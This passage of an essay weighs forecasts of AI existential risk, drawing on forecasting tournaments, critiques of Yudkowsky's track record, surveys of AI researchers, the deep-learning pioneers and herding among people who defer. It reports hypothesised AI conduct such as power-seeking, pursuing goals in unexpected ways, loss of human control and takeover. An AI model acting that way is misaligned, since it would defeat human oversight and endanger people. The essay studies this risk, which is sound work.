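The accuracy results are consistent with this. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, so the better forecasters were about as worried as the rest. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because thirty-eight questions give only a rough measure of each person's skill, which can hide weak correlations. But for now, a good score in the tournament is no reason to prefer someone's estimate of the chance of extinction.

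Signposts may work better, because forecasters can choose them to separate the two sides. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The tournament also has a few such questions. One asks whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

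### Newer forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who had allowed six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have done quite well. This counts against discounting those leaders' forecasts because they have something to sell. However, optimists tend to look like good forecasters when progress is fast, just as cautious forecasters did when climate technology progressed slowly.

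Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the eighth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Panellists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity as an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

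The same round shows how quickly a short-range forecast can go out of date. The panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

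AI systems are now good at short-range forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The benchmark takes questions from prediction markets and from data such as share prices. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests on Metaculus, finds that professional forecasters beat the bots in every comparison up to May. But the last of its four team contests used questions from the second quarter of 2025, and models have improved since.

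If software can match superforecasters on such questions, a person's good score on them becomes a weaker reason to consult that person. But the software's forecasts of AGI's effects would be as hard to check as a person's, so matching superforecasters wouldn't by itself justify asking the software instead.

### Yudkowsky's track record

Most people who speak publicly about AI risk have never entered a forecasting tournament, so a reader has to piece together their track record from old writings. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, did this for Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that people were adopting this view because of who held it.

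Garfinkel's two clearest examples are early predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the third example, a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and very little computing power to write an AI that could rewrite itself. AI progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concludes that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence, and that his risk estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

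Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked". They can suggest a bias, but nobody counted the predictions that came true, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. Few of the predictions had probabilities attached, so most can't be scored the way the Olympiad forecasts can.

In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided big claims. He gave more weight to the fact that the effective altruism community, where this debate took place, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. His first point is good, but the second relies on something close to the peer recognition that Ericsson distrusted, since Yudkowsky had done much to persuade that community himself.

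Garfinkel replied that being an original thinker is different from giving accurate probabilities. Ngo proposed correcting for the overconfidence but still listening. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everybody else gives them 10%, one could halve his figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight. The result is 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 20%. That is twice what one would believe by ignoring him, a difference Ngo considered small for most funding decisions.

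Another researcher, Rohin Shah, thought the exact numbers could matter far more. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic has only a ten-thousandth of its usual value, because it helps only in the one case in 10,000 where we survive AI. At 50%, it keeps half its value. Judging thinkers by their originality, as Ngo does, can help someone decide whether to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but someone choosing between AI and pandemics needs a probability, and a thinker's originality is a poor guide to whether their probability is right.

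Garfinkel later conceded that he had not adequately supported the post's central claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He would now either defend that claim properly or present the examples only as some evidence about how reliable the estimates are. He still thinks the examples show a bias towards dramatic predictions. Some critics had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, but he replied that people who write such essays don't usually go on to found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent the disaster they predicted.

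## Deciding how much weight ML researchers' views deserve

People are more likely to adopt the view of AI risk they hear AI researchers hold, whether worried or dismissive, than to form one by studying Yudkowsky's old predictions. Whether they should defer to researchers depends on the question, because machine learning (ML) researchers know much more about some parts of the subject than others.

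ML researchers are experts on how current systems work, so anyone who wants to know why a language model invents references should ask one and mostly believe the answer. AGI's effects on society also depend on economics, politics and the behaviour of companies and governments, in which ML researchers have no special training. Whether a particular system is safe depends on how it behaves in tests and on the safeguards around it, so an evaluator such as METR that has examined the system may be a better guide to its safety than a more distinguished researcher who hasn't.

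Some steps in the argument about AGI are technical, though, and ML researchers' views on those should count for more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, covers a few of them. Respondents rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. More than four in five thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance. Respondents also read Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. Some 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today.

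ML researchers also disagree with one another, partly according to where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in the summer of 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, lab researchers will know things about AI progress that academics can't see. Lab researchers also have money and careers at stake, but it isn't obvious which way that sways their views, because a company gains if people think its product is powerful and loses if they think it is dangerous.

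### What AI researchers say about extinction

The same 2023 survey is the usual source for what AI researchers think about extinction. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. Each saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% for the question about AI advances in general, 5% for the version with a limit of 100 years, and 10% for the version about people being unable to control the AI.

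These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups that saw them should have been similar. Describing a specific route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. It also mattered whether people named a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when people named years and 34 years away when they named probabilities.

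At least one of the guesses about particular tasks already looks poor. Respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics without human help. Three years later, the mathematician Alpöge and the AI Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The AI had human help, so the proof doesn't strictly meet the survey's condition, but 27 years now seems far too long. Grace and her colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

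AI Impacts has since published results from the 2024 round. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes those researchers' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Objections to the survey

The most common objection is that worried people were more likely to reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and so may never have opened the survey. Grace answers this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so probably no more than about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Even if everyone in that group was a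 safety researcher and gave the highest estimates in the survey, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the present answers, which is also 5%.

Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about AI.

This result fits poorly with Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, people who could hardly remember thinking about the subject should have given much less than 5%. Both findings could still hold, because thinking about AI's effects is different from reading about instrumental convergence, and those who had thought a lot gave a higher median, 9%. But 5% from someone who has never considered the question may mean little more than "unlikely, but who knows?"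 The 5% figure helps rule out bias in who replied but adds little evidence about the risk.

A table in the preprint makes the effect of thinking look far larger. In it, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% must be wrong, because the next table puts the same group's median for extremely bad outcomes at 5%. It was probably swapped with the 41% that the first table gives for extremely good outcomes.

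Researchers who didn't reply could still be either more or less worried than those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

A different objection is that people say 5% when they mean something tiny. The organisers of the forecasting tournament found that college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold when the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. This reply addresses rounding, but not the possibility that many people have no settled number in mind and take one from the form of the question.

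Grace accepts that the estimates are unreliable, but argues that they can still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. Refuting it doesn't require an accurate forecast. In a separate question that every respondent saw, about 1,560 gave "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, at least a 5% chance. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thought the chance was zero, those respondents would still be about 8% of the researchers AI Impacts reached.

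Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This complaint could be right even if 5% is a good estimate, because it is about what society should work on first.

### Why only 3% named extinction as their main worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in June and July 2024. They included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

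Both results can be true, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. AI Impacts' respondents seem to have been much like this. Of eleven scenarios, they were most concerned about the spread of false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. An open question that asks for one worry also leaves out second choices, so if every researcher ranked extinction second, the result would be 0%.

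The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues drew their categories. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4%, and had smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into several of them. Grouping categories raises the percentages for other worries as well. For example, nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

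The samples differ as well. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to people who had posted AI-related preprints, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They offered no payment and calculated a response rate of 7.6%.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks the public already cares about rather than speculate about future ones. Their 3% figure is fair evidence that most researchers would not put extinction first. But the survey didn't ask how probable researchers think extinction is, so the figure is not evidence that they consider it very improbable.

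Researchers' opinions may also have shifted since AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which 35% of respondents thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The 2023 question did not offer stopping as an answer, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

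### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

A survey counts every researcher equally, but many people give special weight to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Together with Yann LeCun, they pioneered deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that led to today's AI. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Bengio a Turing Award, and Field lists both among the researchers who argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun is unconvinced that AI poses any existential risk.

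An online essay, *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, gives a good reason to listen to these researchers. When they started, most of the field favoured symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules. They chose neural networks and stuck with them through the lean years from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. In effect, they made a long-range prediction about AI that most experts rejected, and they were right. Ericsson would have given that successful prediction more weight than their prizes.

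But one correct prediction is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because some people in every field persist with unfashionable ideas, and we call them pioneers only if the ideas work. The essay also suggests that the pioneers were right partly by luck. They liked neural networks because brains have them, whereas the networks probably succeed because they can represent information in a very large number of dimensions. A commenter objects that the brain's abilities were a sensible reason to copy it. The pioneers also failed to foresee the recent acceleration in AI, as did nearly everyone else.

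ML researchers' achievements bear on only part of the question. According to a comment on the essay, Hinton became worried while working on a learning method closer to the brain's, when he realised that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, would beat any method inspired by the brain. Few people are better placed to make that judgement, and it is a reason to expect machines to surpass us. But it isn't evidence about what they would do afterwards, and on that question Hinton has to rely on the same arguments as everyone else.

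Anyone who trusts Hinton and Bengio because of what they built must also consider LeCun, who built comparable things and disagrees with them about AI risk. One could discount LeCun's view because Facebook made him its head of AI research in 2013, and give the other two extra credit for warning about their own life's work. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about motives rather than achievement. The essay recommends giving all three more weight than most sources, but giving any single expert less weight on AI risk than on most other subjects. This advice is sound, and it implies that Hinton's warning should lead most people to take the arguments seriously without adopting his conclusion.

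### Herding

If many people defer, their agreement stops being independent evidence. Suppose one member of a group of ten studies AI risk and arrives at 20%. The other nine would each have said 2%, but out of respect for their colleague they move halfway, to 11%. A newcomer who averages the ten stated views gets about 12%, although the members' own estimates average less than 4%. One person's opinion gets more than half the weight in the newcomer's figure. If the newcomer also defers, the next person to ask will find eleven people who seem to agree, although nobody has checked anything new.

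Some people conclude that nobody should defer. The usual reply is to keep two estimates, one from your own reasoning alone and one that takes other people's views into account. You act on the second but report the first when asked what you think. In the example, the nine would say 2%, so the newcomer would have ten separate judgements. This is good advice, but it takes discipline, and someone who has followed the debate for years may no longer know what they would have thought alone.

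People who publicly endorse a view seldom say whether they reached it independently or are trusting someone else's judgment. In September 2026, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, whose work Muehlhauser had held up as an example in 2013, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The pioneers' support adds a good deal if they reached that view separately, but if they mostly trust Christiano, counting each of them means counting his view several times.

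### Combining the estimates

A reader who wants a single number has to decide how much weight each group deserves. The table gives three often-cited medians. The safety leaders attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. The superforecasters took part in the 2022 tournament, where the median AI expert gave 3%.

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
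| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The questions differ so much that any combined figure is only illustrative. The superforecasters' question leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, which several of the safety leaders considered more likely than extinction.

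With equal weights, the average is (5 + 25 + 0.38) / 3, or about 10%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the safety leaders. One could argue that they should get less weight because people who work on existential risk have mostly decided already that it is serious. If they get 10% of the weight and the other groups get 45% each, the average is 0.45 × 5 + 0.10 × 25 + 0.45 × 0.38, or about 5%. Weights that favour the safety leaders could also be defended, because they are the group most likely to know the arguments and because the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the tournament.

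Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The three medians correspond to odds of 1 to 19, 1 to 3 and about 1 to 262. The cube root of 19 × 3 × 262 is about 25, so the combined odds are about 1 to 25, or roughly 4%. This method is much more sensitive to very low estimates than the simple average. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundred times lower, the simple average would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall below 1%. A reader who doubts that anyone can tell 0.38% from 0.0038% on such a question has a reason to prefer the simple average.

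The choice of groups and method affects the result more than the wording of AI Impacts' question does. Replacing the 5% with the 10% from the loss-of-control version raises the equal-weight average only to about 12%.

All three medians are also somewhat out of date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their AI timelines in November 2026 after a METR report. At the time, Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. The superforecasters gave their 0.38% in 2022, before most of the progress that prompted those revisions.
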